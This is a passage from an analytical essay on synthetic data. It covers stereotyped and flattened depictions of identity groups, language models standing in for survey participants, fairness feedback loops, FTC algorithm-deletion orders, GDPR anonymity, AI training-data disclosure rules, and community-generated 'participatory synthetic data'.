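A similar problem arises with text. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that when a team tries to generate data as a member of a marginalised group, "it almost feels like a caricature of that group". The practitioner attributed this to the relevant training text being mostly about these groups and not by them. For instance, a model asked to write as a deaf teenager may have learned about deaf people mainly from medical pages, charity appeals and newspaper features, most of them by hearing adults, so it will probably write about deafness much more than a deaf teenager would.

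Developers who try to avoid this problem can make it worse. An expert in the same study noted that a model trained to be inoffensive may answer an identity prompt so generically that the identity disappears. A curator may therefore have to choose between a stereotype and a character with no particular background. Another expert thought the generic version was itself culturally specific, because it usually defaulted to Western norms.

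The practitioners struggled to detect either fault. One team measured diversity by counting how many of a thousand outputs were not duplicates, but a thousand different sentences can all express the same stereotype. Another practitioner found no clear way to tell whether generated data reflected an under-represented group accurately. One expert opposed any use of synthetic data in evaluation because test questions that misrepresent a minority can make a model look safer for that minority than it is.

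These are opinions from interviews, but a large experiment supports them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When the models were asked to answer as a member of a group, they often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members. Their answers also varied less than real people's.

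### Simulated people in place of participants

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of people they would otherwise survey, interview or pay to label data. Draft guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, counts these simulated participants as a form of synthetic data. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential critique, reviewed 16 proposals for substitution, 13 from research papers or technical reports and three from commercial products. Fourteen cited speed or scale, and eight cited cost. One put the price of using models at about a thirtieth of the price of hiring workers on a crowdsourcing site. Eight cited diversity, since a researcher can add a demographic group by naming it in a prompt.

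Agnew and colleagues distinguish faults that better models might fix from faults they could not. One that might be fixed is that the models of the time reproduced the opinions of liberal, well-educated, high-earning people best, and did worse for people who were older, religious or widowed. A model's information about public opinion also stops updating when its training ends.

Tests from the following year suggest that this first kind of fault had shrunk but not disappeared. *SimBench* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 datasets of human behaviour and opinion. The best model scored 40.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Larger models did better, but all had particular difficulty with specific demographic groups. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues built simulated copies of real Americans from extensive data about each person, then compared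 the copies' answers with the originals' on 164 measures. The average correlation was about 0.2, so the copies' answers accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The copies were more accurate for people who were educated, well-off or politically moderate, much as Agnew and colleagues would have expected.

Other results look much better. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model to simulate each person. The simulations matched participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only a person's demographic details scored 71 per cent. Using the interviews also narrowed the differences in accuracy between racial and political groups.

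These figures conflict less than they seem to. A simulation can match many survey answers by always giving the most common one, but its correlation with real answers is high only if it gets the differences between people right. The large improvement in the interview study also came from asking people about themselves. Similarly, Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 70,000 sets of real survey answers from different groups and reduced the error in predicting group opinions by up to 46 per cent. Simulated participants can apparently extrapolate from what people have already said, but researchers still need to talk to the group first, and again when its opinions change.

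Better models could not remove the objection that replacing participants with simulations transfers decision power to the developer, even if every simulated answer is right. Agnew and colleagues distinguish representation, in which a project reflects and responds to people's interests, from inclusion, in which people have influence over the project. A developer could learn from a perfectly accurate simulation that elderly users dislike a product. But the simulation could not refuse to take part, withdraw its data or complain to a regulator, and the developer could switch it off.

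That argument is persuasive for decisions but less so for some other uses of simulation. Agnew and colleagues grant that low prices would help researchers outside large companies most, and that using a model could spare people from work such as provoking an AI system into producing abusive text. Few annotators would value that work as a form of influence. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) takes the sensible middle position that simulations should complement human participants, not replace them. For example, a researcher might use a simulation to find confusing questions in a survey before giving it to real people.

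### Experiments in which synthetic data helped

There is good evidence that generated examples can reduce differences in error between groups. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added generated images to real ones for three diagnostic tasks, involving tissue samples, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. This made diagnosis more accurate for under-represented groups, especially on images from sources not included in the training data. *Ethics aware face recognition aided by synthetic face images* addresses cases where developers have only a few photographs whose subjects agreed to their use. It generates faces of specified races to even out a recognition system's performance across races.

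Recognition systems trained on synthetic faces can now also match the overall accuracy of systems trained on some real datasets. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports accuracies of 95.67 and 94.91 per cent for the two best synthetic sets, compared with 94.70 per cent for CASIA-WebFace, the collection in Whitney and Norman's case. This weakens any claim that generated faces are too unrealistic to be useful. But overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the test and its error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, overall accuracy falls by a quarter of a percentage point. The two best synthetic sets are also private, so outsiders cannot inspect how they depict people. The best public synthetic sets scored slightly lower, at 93.52 and 93.22 per cent.

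Outsiders as well as developers can use generated faces to test recognition systems for bias across demographic groups. *SIG* (2024) presents a method for generating faces and a dataset, ControlFace10k, to help with such tests. An evaluator can vary one feature, such as pose, while holding the rest constant, which is hard to do with real photographs. Evaluators still need to check the results against real people, since a system might do equally well on every group's generated faces because those faces leave out whatever causes its errors on real ones.

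### When generated data feeds back into training

The gains can disappear if models learn from one another's outputs for several generations. Suppose 70 per cent of the nurses in the original data are women. If a model samples faithfully, about 70 per cent of the nurses it generates will be women. But developers often set models to favour likely outputs, and in a simple case one common setting amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling the results so they add up to one. The share of women then becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent. If the next model learns from that output and uses the same setting, the share rises to 97 per cent, and one round later to 99.9 per cent. *Data Feedback Loops* finds more generally that how much bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

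Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed such effects over many generations of models. They found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline even when the original data was unbiased. As a remedy, they simulated selecting each batch of training examples so that it represented the groups properly. This made the later models fairer, but it requires someone to decide what proper representation is and to know which group each example belongs to.

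A newer experiment followed the early stages in language models. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small model on 27,752 real biographies of men and women in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this five times and discarding the earlier synthetic text each time. The model wrote the biographies either by continuing the openings of real ones or by imitating three real examples. The gender gap in the table is a score based on how differently the model recognises men's and women's professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

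| Rounds of synthetic data | Gender gap (continuing) | MMLU (continuing) | Gender gap (imitating) | MMLU (imitating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

After one round, the gender gap had widened while general knowledge had barely changed. Proskurina and colleagues' main point is that a developer who watched only the usual measures could therefore miss the growing bias. With the imitated biographies, the gap later closed again, but this was unhelpful because by then the model was doing no better than guessing on MMLU and had become much worse at identifying anyone's profession.

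The experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters and discarded old data at each step, which the research on model collapse found to be the harshest procedure. Training on the real biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, slightly more than the first synthetic round did with continued biographies. The finding is a good reason to measure bias separately from general ability, but it doesn't show that ordinary developers, who mix generated text with human-made data, are producing more biased models.

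### When balancing works and who sets the target

The experiments suggest that balancing works best when a group is under-represented but the developer has enough varied examples for a generator to learn from. A hospital with several hundred photographs of a disease on dark skin may get useful extra training images, while one with only five probably will not. The developer also needs to keep the real examples and test the system on real members of the group, preferably people who identified themselves as members. Balancing cannot help much when the categories themselves are wrong, or when a model has learned about a group mainly from outsiders.

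Even when the technique works, someone has to decide what counts as balanced. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) explains that developers can generate fair data from unfair data by building a definition of fairness into the generator, but these definitions often conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. Lending to everyone who would repay treats reliable men and women alike, but more men get loans. Lending to 50 of each equalises the numbers, but at least ten reliable men are refused and at least ten women get loans they will not repay. Developers can build a generator to follow either rule, but the lender still has to choose one.

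In *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, Tiwald and Ebert (2021) describe a version of American census records that they generated to control for gender and racial bias. They worked at Mostly AI, an Austrian company that sells synthetic data, and hoped to teach algorithms from "the worlds that we strive to live in". Many people would prefer that to copying historical discrimination, but the "we" here was a vendor and its customers. Records with smaller inequalities might be good for training a hiring system but would badly mislead an economist studying pay. Anyone who publishes such data should say which inequalities they removed, so that the people it depicts can at least dispute the choice.

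### Generated difference and lived difference

Jacobsen doubts that a better target would be enough. To generate diversity, he argues, a company must treat race, age and gender as separate settings that it can adjust and recombine. He quotes Datagen's advice to spread variation evenly across a list that includes ethnicities, ages, genders, lighting conditions and types of smartphone camera. The vendor treats all of these as sources of variation that make a model more robust. But ethnicity, unlike camera type, matters in ways that no setting can express, because people have faced discrimination over their ethnicity and have a stake in how the police use the system.

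His earlier article, *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data* (2023), describes the political consequence. A group left out of a dataset has a complaint that a developer must answer, perhaps by negotiating with its members. If the developer can generate the missing faces, it can include the group without its cooperation, and the complaint loses much of its force. The argument fits the companies Jacobsen examines, one of which advertised that without real data there is no real risk. He studies their claims and methods but does not measure how people are affected when a system learns from generated faces.

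Whether synthetic data needs to reflect lived differences between groups depends partly on the task. A Black woman whom a shop's cameras keep mistaking for a thief benefits if training on generated faces reduces the errors, whether or not those faces reflect anything of her life. The same improvement would also help the shop identify her when she would rather go unrecognised. A lower error rate doesn't determine whether the shop should use facial recognition on its customers at all.

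## Consent, deletion and disclosure when data is generated

Shoppers rarely have any say over whether a store scans their faces. But under American law, a regulator can act against a company that obtained their photographs by deceiving them, and can sometimes make it destroy what it built. Whitney and Norman consider consent the most direct way for people to take part in decisions about the models that affect them, though it mostly works after someone discovers a violation and complains.

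The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so privacy enforcement falls largely to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Deception is often easier to prove. If an app shares photographs after promising not to, the FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was injured.

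Some states add their own rules. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data such as face geometry, and lets individuals sue. Whitney and Norman cite a suit against IBM over Diversity in Faces, a dataset IBM built from public photographs without asking the people in them.

### Deleting the model as well as the data

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, the company told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they switched it on, but for most users it was on by default and could not be turned off. Everalbum also combined faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop recognition software, which it sold to businesses. It kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photographs, the face templates it had made without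 consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

If the FTC had required Everalbum to delete only the photographs, the company would have kept most of their commercial value, because its software had already been trained on them. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, as reasoning that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm developed with it. Companies also fear an order to delete a model more than a modest fine, since a model may be a start-up's main asset. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that lawyers soon began warning clients who worked on machine learning to disclose properly how they used people's data.

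In December 2023 the agency obtained a similar order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, this time for unfairness. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify people it suspected of earlier crimes there. The company and two contractors collected tens of thousands of pictures, many of them low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not tell customers about it. The order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms or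 other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

### Whether the FTC still orders deletion

The FTC still has this remedy in 2026 but seems reluctant to use it. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" but insisted that all options remained available. On the day he spoke, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. Its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

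OkCupid's conduct was very similar to Everalbum's. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the founder of Clarifai, a facial recognition company, asked OkCupid for data in 2014. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, handed over nearly three million user photographs, with location and demographic details, in breach of its own privacy policy. OkCupid's settlement with the FTC bars the site and its parent company from misrepresenting their data practices for 20 years. It imposes no fine because the FTC cannot issue one for this kind of violation.

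The agency did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but in April 2026 the company certified that it had deleted the photographs. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. Users therefore got much of what a deletion order would have given them, but twelve years late and without an order against Clarifai, which held the models. The Next Web notes that nobody knows whether other models derived from Clarifai's still exist.

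Other signs suggest a retreat. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC then cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The case did not concern consent, but it shows that the agency is willing to undo past settlements. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection work, has also questioned how often privacy promises are material. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), he argued that people often choose products for price or function and treat privacy as secondary. If the agency adopts that view widely, it will find fewer broken privacy promises deceptive, whether or not the data is synthetic.

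FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress that the agency's main legal power was not ideally suited to the modern data economy and asked for a national privacy law, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026).

### How generation weakens the remedy

Whitney and Norman wrote when the FTC still readily ordered deletion. They argue that synthetic data would hinder even a determined regulator.

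Part of the difficulty is that a generated record does not identify anyone who might complain. The FTC opened its OkCupid investigation after a 2019 newspaper article described the transfer. Suppose Clarifai had instead used the photographs to train a face generator and given other companies only the generated faces. An OkCupid member who searched those companies' datasets would not have found her picture, and the companies might honestly have believed that their data came from no real person.

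Investigators could still work backwards if every company kept good records, but data lineage becomes harder to follow as developers alter, filter and mix datasets. For example, if investigators can trace 80 per cent of the items at each step, and gaps occur independently, they can trace only 41 per cent through four steps (0.8^4). Kapania and colleagues found that practitioners rarely prioritised documentation, and that some thought their code or prompts could replace it. One described "multiple failed attempts" to document synthetic data better, and said the documentation did not fit the team's pace. Even with good records, the agency has to check that a company has deleted everything, and Whitney and Norman think this already requires a good deal of trust.

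The wording of deletion orders is less of a problem. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* summarises the order as covering "any data, models, or algorithms derived from" the photographs and videos, which seems to include synthetic faces generated from them. The FTC would still have to prove where the faces came from. It might also hesitate to make a company destroy a large model if only a thousandth of the model's training examples came from an unlawfully trained generator.

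### If Rite Aid had used synthetic faces

Whitney and Norman ask what would have happened if Rite Aid had trained its system on synthetic data. By their account, the company trained it on footage from its stores without customers' consent, so the FTC could have intervened before anyone made a false accusation. If the faces had been synthetic, the FTC would have had to rely solely on its power to act against unfair practices, which they doubt would be enough in most cases. Rite Aid had skipped even basic risk assessments and had violated an earlier order, and because it settled, no court ruled on how far the FTC can use this power against a more careful company.

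The FTC described the pictures as a watchlist against which the system compared customers, and did not mention any training by Rite Aid, which weakens part of this argument. A developer can replace training photographs with generated ones, but a store that wants to recognise particular suspects needs real pictures of them and has to scan real customers. In the hypothetical case, Rite Aid would still have held tens of thousands of photographs, concealed the system and failed to test it, so the FTC could have brought much the same complaint.

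Rite Aid would, however, have had less to delete if the software had been developed from generated faces. An order to destroy algorithms developed from the watchlist would not cover that software, so the supplier could go on selling it and Rite Aid could use it again after five years. Synthetic training data would matter more for systems that need no watchlist, such as software that guesses a customer's age or mood, because the training photographs may be the only pictures the developer keeps. Without those photographs, a regulator would have to show how the system treats people, which usually means waiting until a business has started using it.

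### When European data protection law still applies

In Europe, a company may need a legal justification for using personal data even if it hasn't deceived anyone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people and exempts anonymous information. Synthetic data can fall into either category.

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on 5,000 patients' records and uses it to produce 50,000 new ones. Training the generator is a use of personal data, so under the GDPR the hospital must have a legal basis for it and meet the stricter conditions for health data. The new records fall outside the GDPR only if nobody could identify a patient from them by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. European regulators' 2014 guidance on anonymisation gives three tests: whether someone could single out a person, link separate records about the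 same person, or infer something about them. If the generator reproduced the record of the hospital's only 94-year-old transplant patient with a different postcode, her neighbours might well recognise her.

Generators sometimes copy their training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 training images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, choosing heavily duplicated images because these were the most likely to have been memorised. They obtained close copies of 109, or about 0.03 per cent. That rate is low, but a copied photograph could identify the person in it. Susser and Seeman note that some "partially synthetic" datasets also contain genuine records, which can leak. They cite a scale from Britain's statistics office that runs from datasets preserving only the structure of the original, such as which columns it has, to replicas that reproduce complicated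 relationships between the columns. The replicas are more useful for research but carry a greater risk of disclosure.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, applied similar reasoning to models in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. European regulators can also order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model. But the board accepted that the GDPR may not apply to later use of such a model if the developer has made it anonymous. The regulator could still punish the unlawful training, but the company might keep the benefit, which is the outcome Slaughter wanted to prevent.

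Two developments in 2025 could take more synthetic data outside data protection law. In September the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data stripped of names may still be personal for an organisation that can restore them, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means to. A hospital might therefore have to treat generated records as personal while a start-up that receives them does not. In November the European Commission proposed a package, the Digital Omnibus, that would write a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. It would also confirm that developers may train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interests", as long as people can object. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, and in February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged them to reject the new definition.

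European law also encourages some uses of synthetic data. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. A developer following that rule would expose fewer people's data, but could measure bias on invented members of a group instead of real ones.

### Data and its constituents

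Companies that collect data from people are expected to have consent procedures, keep the data secure and show some respect for privacy. Calling data "synthetic" suggests that these duties no longer apply, even when a system built with the data will be used to watch or judge the same people. Susser and Seeman call the people whom data represents and affects its "constituents". They think good data governance should involve the public in deciding what to build, whereas enthusiasts for synthetic data want to reduce people's role.

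Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024) argue in *Generating reality and silencing debate* that when critics raise bias or surveillance as a political problem, companies respond with a technical product that appears to solve it. They describe how a supplier such as IDEMIA, which sells identification technology to police forces, might produce "fictional" crime footage. Someone writes a stereotypical crime scene from statistics and customers' suggestions, actors perform it, and a generator multiplies the recording into training data. The actors can consent, but nobody has to ask the people who resemble the scripted criminal or live in the kind of district chosen for the scene, who also have an interest in the script. Helm and colleagues conclude that such questions move from public debate to companies' data science departments.

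A visible link to real people can help critics challenge a dataset. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, after journalists and researchers revealed whose faces it contained, including those of writers and academics who had criticised surveillance. Nobody could identify people this way in a set of generated faces.

Several of the responsible-AI specialists whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed thought that generating synthetic data removes opportunities to contest how developers use data. One also rejected the idea that it gives everyone more privacy, arguing that a teacher model must have learned about real members of a group to generate good data about them, so the quality of the data depends on "how well it is violating someone else's privacy". These are opinions, and the study did not follow any complaint that failed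 because the data was synthetic. The argument is plausible, but its best support comes from successful complaints about real data.

### The case for generating data anyway

A person can be better off outside a dataset even if she loses influence over it. Whitney and Norman cite evidence that recognition systems identify a person more accurately when her face is in the training set. Someone who fears being tracked may therefore prefer that developers use generated faces, even if this deprives her of a legal claim. Susser and Seeman accept that synthetic data is valuable for research on tax or medical records, which few taxpayers or patients would want published.

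The protection can be mathematically precise. A generator satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two collections of records that differ only by one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without it)

Under differential privacy with an ε of 0.1, including a person's data makes any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely than leaving it out. With an ε of 5, including it could make a result about 148 times as likely, so a company that advertises differential privacy without giving the value of ε has promised very little. The guarantee still holds after any later processing that does not use the original records, so, unlike consent, it protects a person even after companies that kept no records have altered the data four times.

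Most generators offer no differential privacy guarantee, and those that do add random noise, which tends to distort data about small groups most. Helm and colleagues cite research by Theresa Stadler and others, which found that the privacy gains from publishing synthetic data are unpredictable. Differential privacy also does not prevent a model from inferring things about people from patterns in their group. If a lender's model learns that people in one district repay less often, a resident may pay more for a loan whether or not her own record was in the data.

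Asking for consent does not always protect people who refuse it. Whitney and Norman quote Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum's warning about a "tyranny of the minority", in which information that a few people volunteer reveals the same things about everyone else. If one in twenty patients agrees to share records, a model may learn enough from them to make predictions about the other nineteen. Those who do agree have often accepted long terms without reading them. Companies in Europe may not even need consent. In May 2025, a German court refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users who had not objected.

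These are good reasons not to treat consent as a lost ideal. Consent was useful in practice because a broken promise gave a regulator grounds to act, and an individual's privacy can improve while the regulator loses those grounds. Rules about how systems are used could make up for some of the loss. For instance, the Rite Aid order requires the company to notify customers and investigate their complaints if it uses biometric security systems in future, regardless of how the software was trained.

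### What developers have to disclose

Disclosure laws could help regulators and the public trace data lineage. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing the duty in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

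California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. It sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on the state's general law against unfair competition.

| What the public learns | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
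| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Which teacher models it used | Yes, if they are on the market | No |
| How much data was synthetic | No, only broad ranges for each type of content | No, only general ranges for the datasets |
| Where the teacher's own data came from | Mainly through the teacher's own summary | No |

The *K2-Horizon* models show how little these disclosures might reveal. Their developers chose to publish details of the synthetic data, but a Californian disclosure could consist only of a statement that they used it, with an optional explanation of why. The EU summary would also name the teacher models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. But Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary of that model's training data, and until then it may be impossible to trace the lineage past Qwen3. The EU template's middle size range for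 text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers who report the same range could have used amounts that differ by a factor of 10,000.

California also defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition fits a generator trained on patients' records well, but it fits geometry proofs that a program writes from rules much less well, so a developer might argue that it doesn't have to mention such proofs.

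The early filings varied in detail. Open projects such as Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Switzerland's Apertus published summaries in the EU's format, which took little extra work because they had already released most of the details. OpenAI and Anthropic published statements for California that described broad categories of sources but did not list individual datasets. Companies' voluntary descriptions can be vaguer still. In its 2025 report on Claude 4, for example, Anthropic included data it had "generated internally", a phrase that leaves unclear whether people or models wrote the data and what material they used. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

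Kapania and colleagues quote a November 2024 draft of the EU's separate code of practice that recommended recording how data was generated as well as the models' names. Such a record would be more useful for tracing data than the names alone, but developers share this kind of documentation mainly with regulators and business customers.

Even a brief disclosure gives a regulator a statement to test. DiResta describes the FTC's case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. The company said it had developed the tool using varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia, but the agency alleged that the underlying model had been trained mainly to classify academic writing. According to Mufarrige, Workado claimed 98.3 per cent accuracy, while its own tests found 53.2 per cent on other kinds of text. That the FTC brought a deception case about training data while otherwise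 retreating suggests that a developer who falsely claimed to have used no personal information could still face action, especially if customers had relied on the claim. People whose data was in the teacher model would benefit only indirectly, because the case would be about deceiving customers.

### Rules based on data or computing power

One proposal for controlling the most capable AI systems is to regulate the supply of data by checking what developers buy from publishers, brokers and annotation firms. Thakur and Hausenloy argue that this stops working when a developer generates its own data, because there are no outside transactions for a regulator to inspect.

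Another approach is to regulate computing power, on the assumption that more capable models need more of it to train. Thakur and Hausenloy point out that distillation weakens this connection. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a student with 8 billion parameters that learns from 1 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^22 calculations. That is about one two-hundredth of the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting the computing used to generate synthetic data. But if a 70-billion-parameter teacher wrote all the tokens, at about two calculations per parameter for each one, that would add 1.4 × 10^23, bringing the total to only about a fiftieth of the threshold. Most of the student's ability might come from the much larger amount of computing used to train the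 teacher, which another company may have paid for.

Thakur and Hausenloy also see synthetic data as a means of control. Developers could generate examples of attacks to make models more robust, fill gaps in datasets, or write training text that reflects values agreed with ethicists and other interested groups. They propose these methods in a short paper without testing them, and acknowledge that people will disagree about which values to promote. A regulator that required such data would gain some influence over models that it could not control through purchases or computing power. The developer would still control the examples it wrote, unless the regulator or the people affected had the right to reject them.

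## The argument for communities generating their own data

Whitney and Norman suggest a more direct way for affected people to control the examples, which is to generate them themselves. They call the result "participatory synthetic data". The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs near the end of their paper, so the argument needs some reconstruction:

1. Much of the harm from synthetic data arises because one organisation decides what the data contains.
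2. A group of people can generate synthetic data about itself.
3. A group that does so regains control over how it appears, supplies context that outsiders would miss, and can agree or refuse to let others use the data.
4. Large firms may have business reasons to use such data, because generated content is spreading on the web and making genuine records harder to identify.

If all this is true, communities could take back some of the power that synthetic data otherwise gives developers, and might find firms willing to use the data they make. Whitney and Norman call this only a "potential solution".

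A group can generate data without deciding much about it. If a company chooses the task, the teacher model and the filters, members who type in prompts are doing the company's work. The proposal depends on which decisions the group makes and whether anyone can overrule them.

Later writers seem to have taken up the worry more than the remedy. Kapania and colleagues stress that synthetic data removes opportunities for people to participate. *Synthetic data as meaningful data. On Responsibility in data ecosystems* (2025) comes closer to the remedy by treating the quality of synthetic data as partly a question of justice and calling for "algorithmic reparation", which broadly means using algorithms to help redress past injustice. On that view, data that closely matches the original records can still be bad if it serves the wrong purpose, and the people it depicts have an obvious claim to help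 judge whether it does.

### What a group could make

Suppose forty wheelchair users in one city want automatic braking systems to recognise them as pedestrians. They write 200 short descriptions of street scenes. One describes a member who pushes herself backwards with her feet, and another describes a member carrying shopping that hides his wheels from the side. A generator then makes 100 variants of each scene, with different weather, streets and clothing, for a total of 20,000 images.

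The group could check every image. At 30 seconds each, this would take 167 hours, or about four hours per member. Most of the practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed looked only at samples, so a small community could review its data more thoroughly than many companies do.

Generating data also lets members keep their own lives private. The woman who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair can describe the movement without letting anyone film her journey to work, and the group can change the street, the wheelchair and her appearance. Companies generate medical records for a similar reason, because privacy rules keep them from using real ones, but in a community project the people whose privacy is at stake decide what to leave out.

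Generating data is especially useful for situations too dangerous to stage. A wheelchair's front wheel might stick in a tram track as a car turns the corner, or the chair might tip off a kerb at night. A developer who relied on recordings would have to wait for such accidents to happen.

### From informing people to letting them decide

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) provides the usual way to describe how much say people have. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to "cure" them. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, allow people to listen, speak or advise, but officials still make the decisions. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen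 control, give citizens a growing share of the decision-making.

Consultation can change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the residents could not have forced the planners to agree. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic and presented this as participation in planning.

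Residents of Philadelphia got much more after they threatened to protest against the city's application for funds. Their organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and over $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own staff. The city's planning agency could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any disagreement with the residents.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), which Whitney and Norman also use, adapts the ladder to data. It describes five levels of participation, drawing on more than 100 case studies. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the wheelchair users and a carmaker.

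| Level | What the organisation promises | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To tell people how it governs the data | The carmaker publishes a description of its wheelchair images |
| Consult | To listen, and explain what difference people's views made | It surveys wheelchair users |
| Involve | To reflect people's concerns directly in its decisions | A panel of users comments on drafts, and the carmaker decides |
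| Collaborate | To follow people's advice as far as possible | Users and engineers design the dataset together |
| Empower | To help people carry out their own decisions | Users govern the dataset, and engineers advise when asked |

Whitney and Norman point out that even the lowest level requires people to be able to see their data. Someone whose scanned face was used to generate thousands of others usually can't.

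### Consultation and veto at each step

Making a dataset involves many decisions, and a group may have a vote on some of them and no say in others. The table below compares consultation with a binding veto at five steps of the pipeline.

| Step | If the carmaker consults the group | If the group has a binding veto |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Members say which dangers worry them, and the carmaker chooses | No work starts on a use they reject, such as identifying individual wheelchair users |
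| Seed examples | Members suggest scenes, and the carmaker picks | No scene goes into a prompt without their approval |
| Teacher model | Members comment on images from a model the carmaker has already chosen | They can reject a model that draws wheelchairs badly, even if another costs more |
| Filtering | Members rate a sample, and the carmaker sets the rules | They can block a rule that discards unusual but real ways of moving |
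| Release | The carmaker tells members who will receive the data | Nobody receives the data if the group objects |

A community that controls the seeds but not the filters has little control over the finished data. Suppose 5 per cent of the generated scenes show people moving backwards, one of the things members most want a car to learn. An automatic check for realism discards 90 per cent of these scenes because they look odd, and 10 per cent of the rest. Backward movement then appears in only about 0.6 per cent of the remaining scenes, even though members approved every seed.

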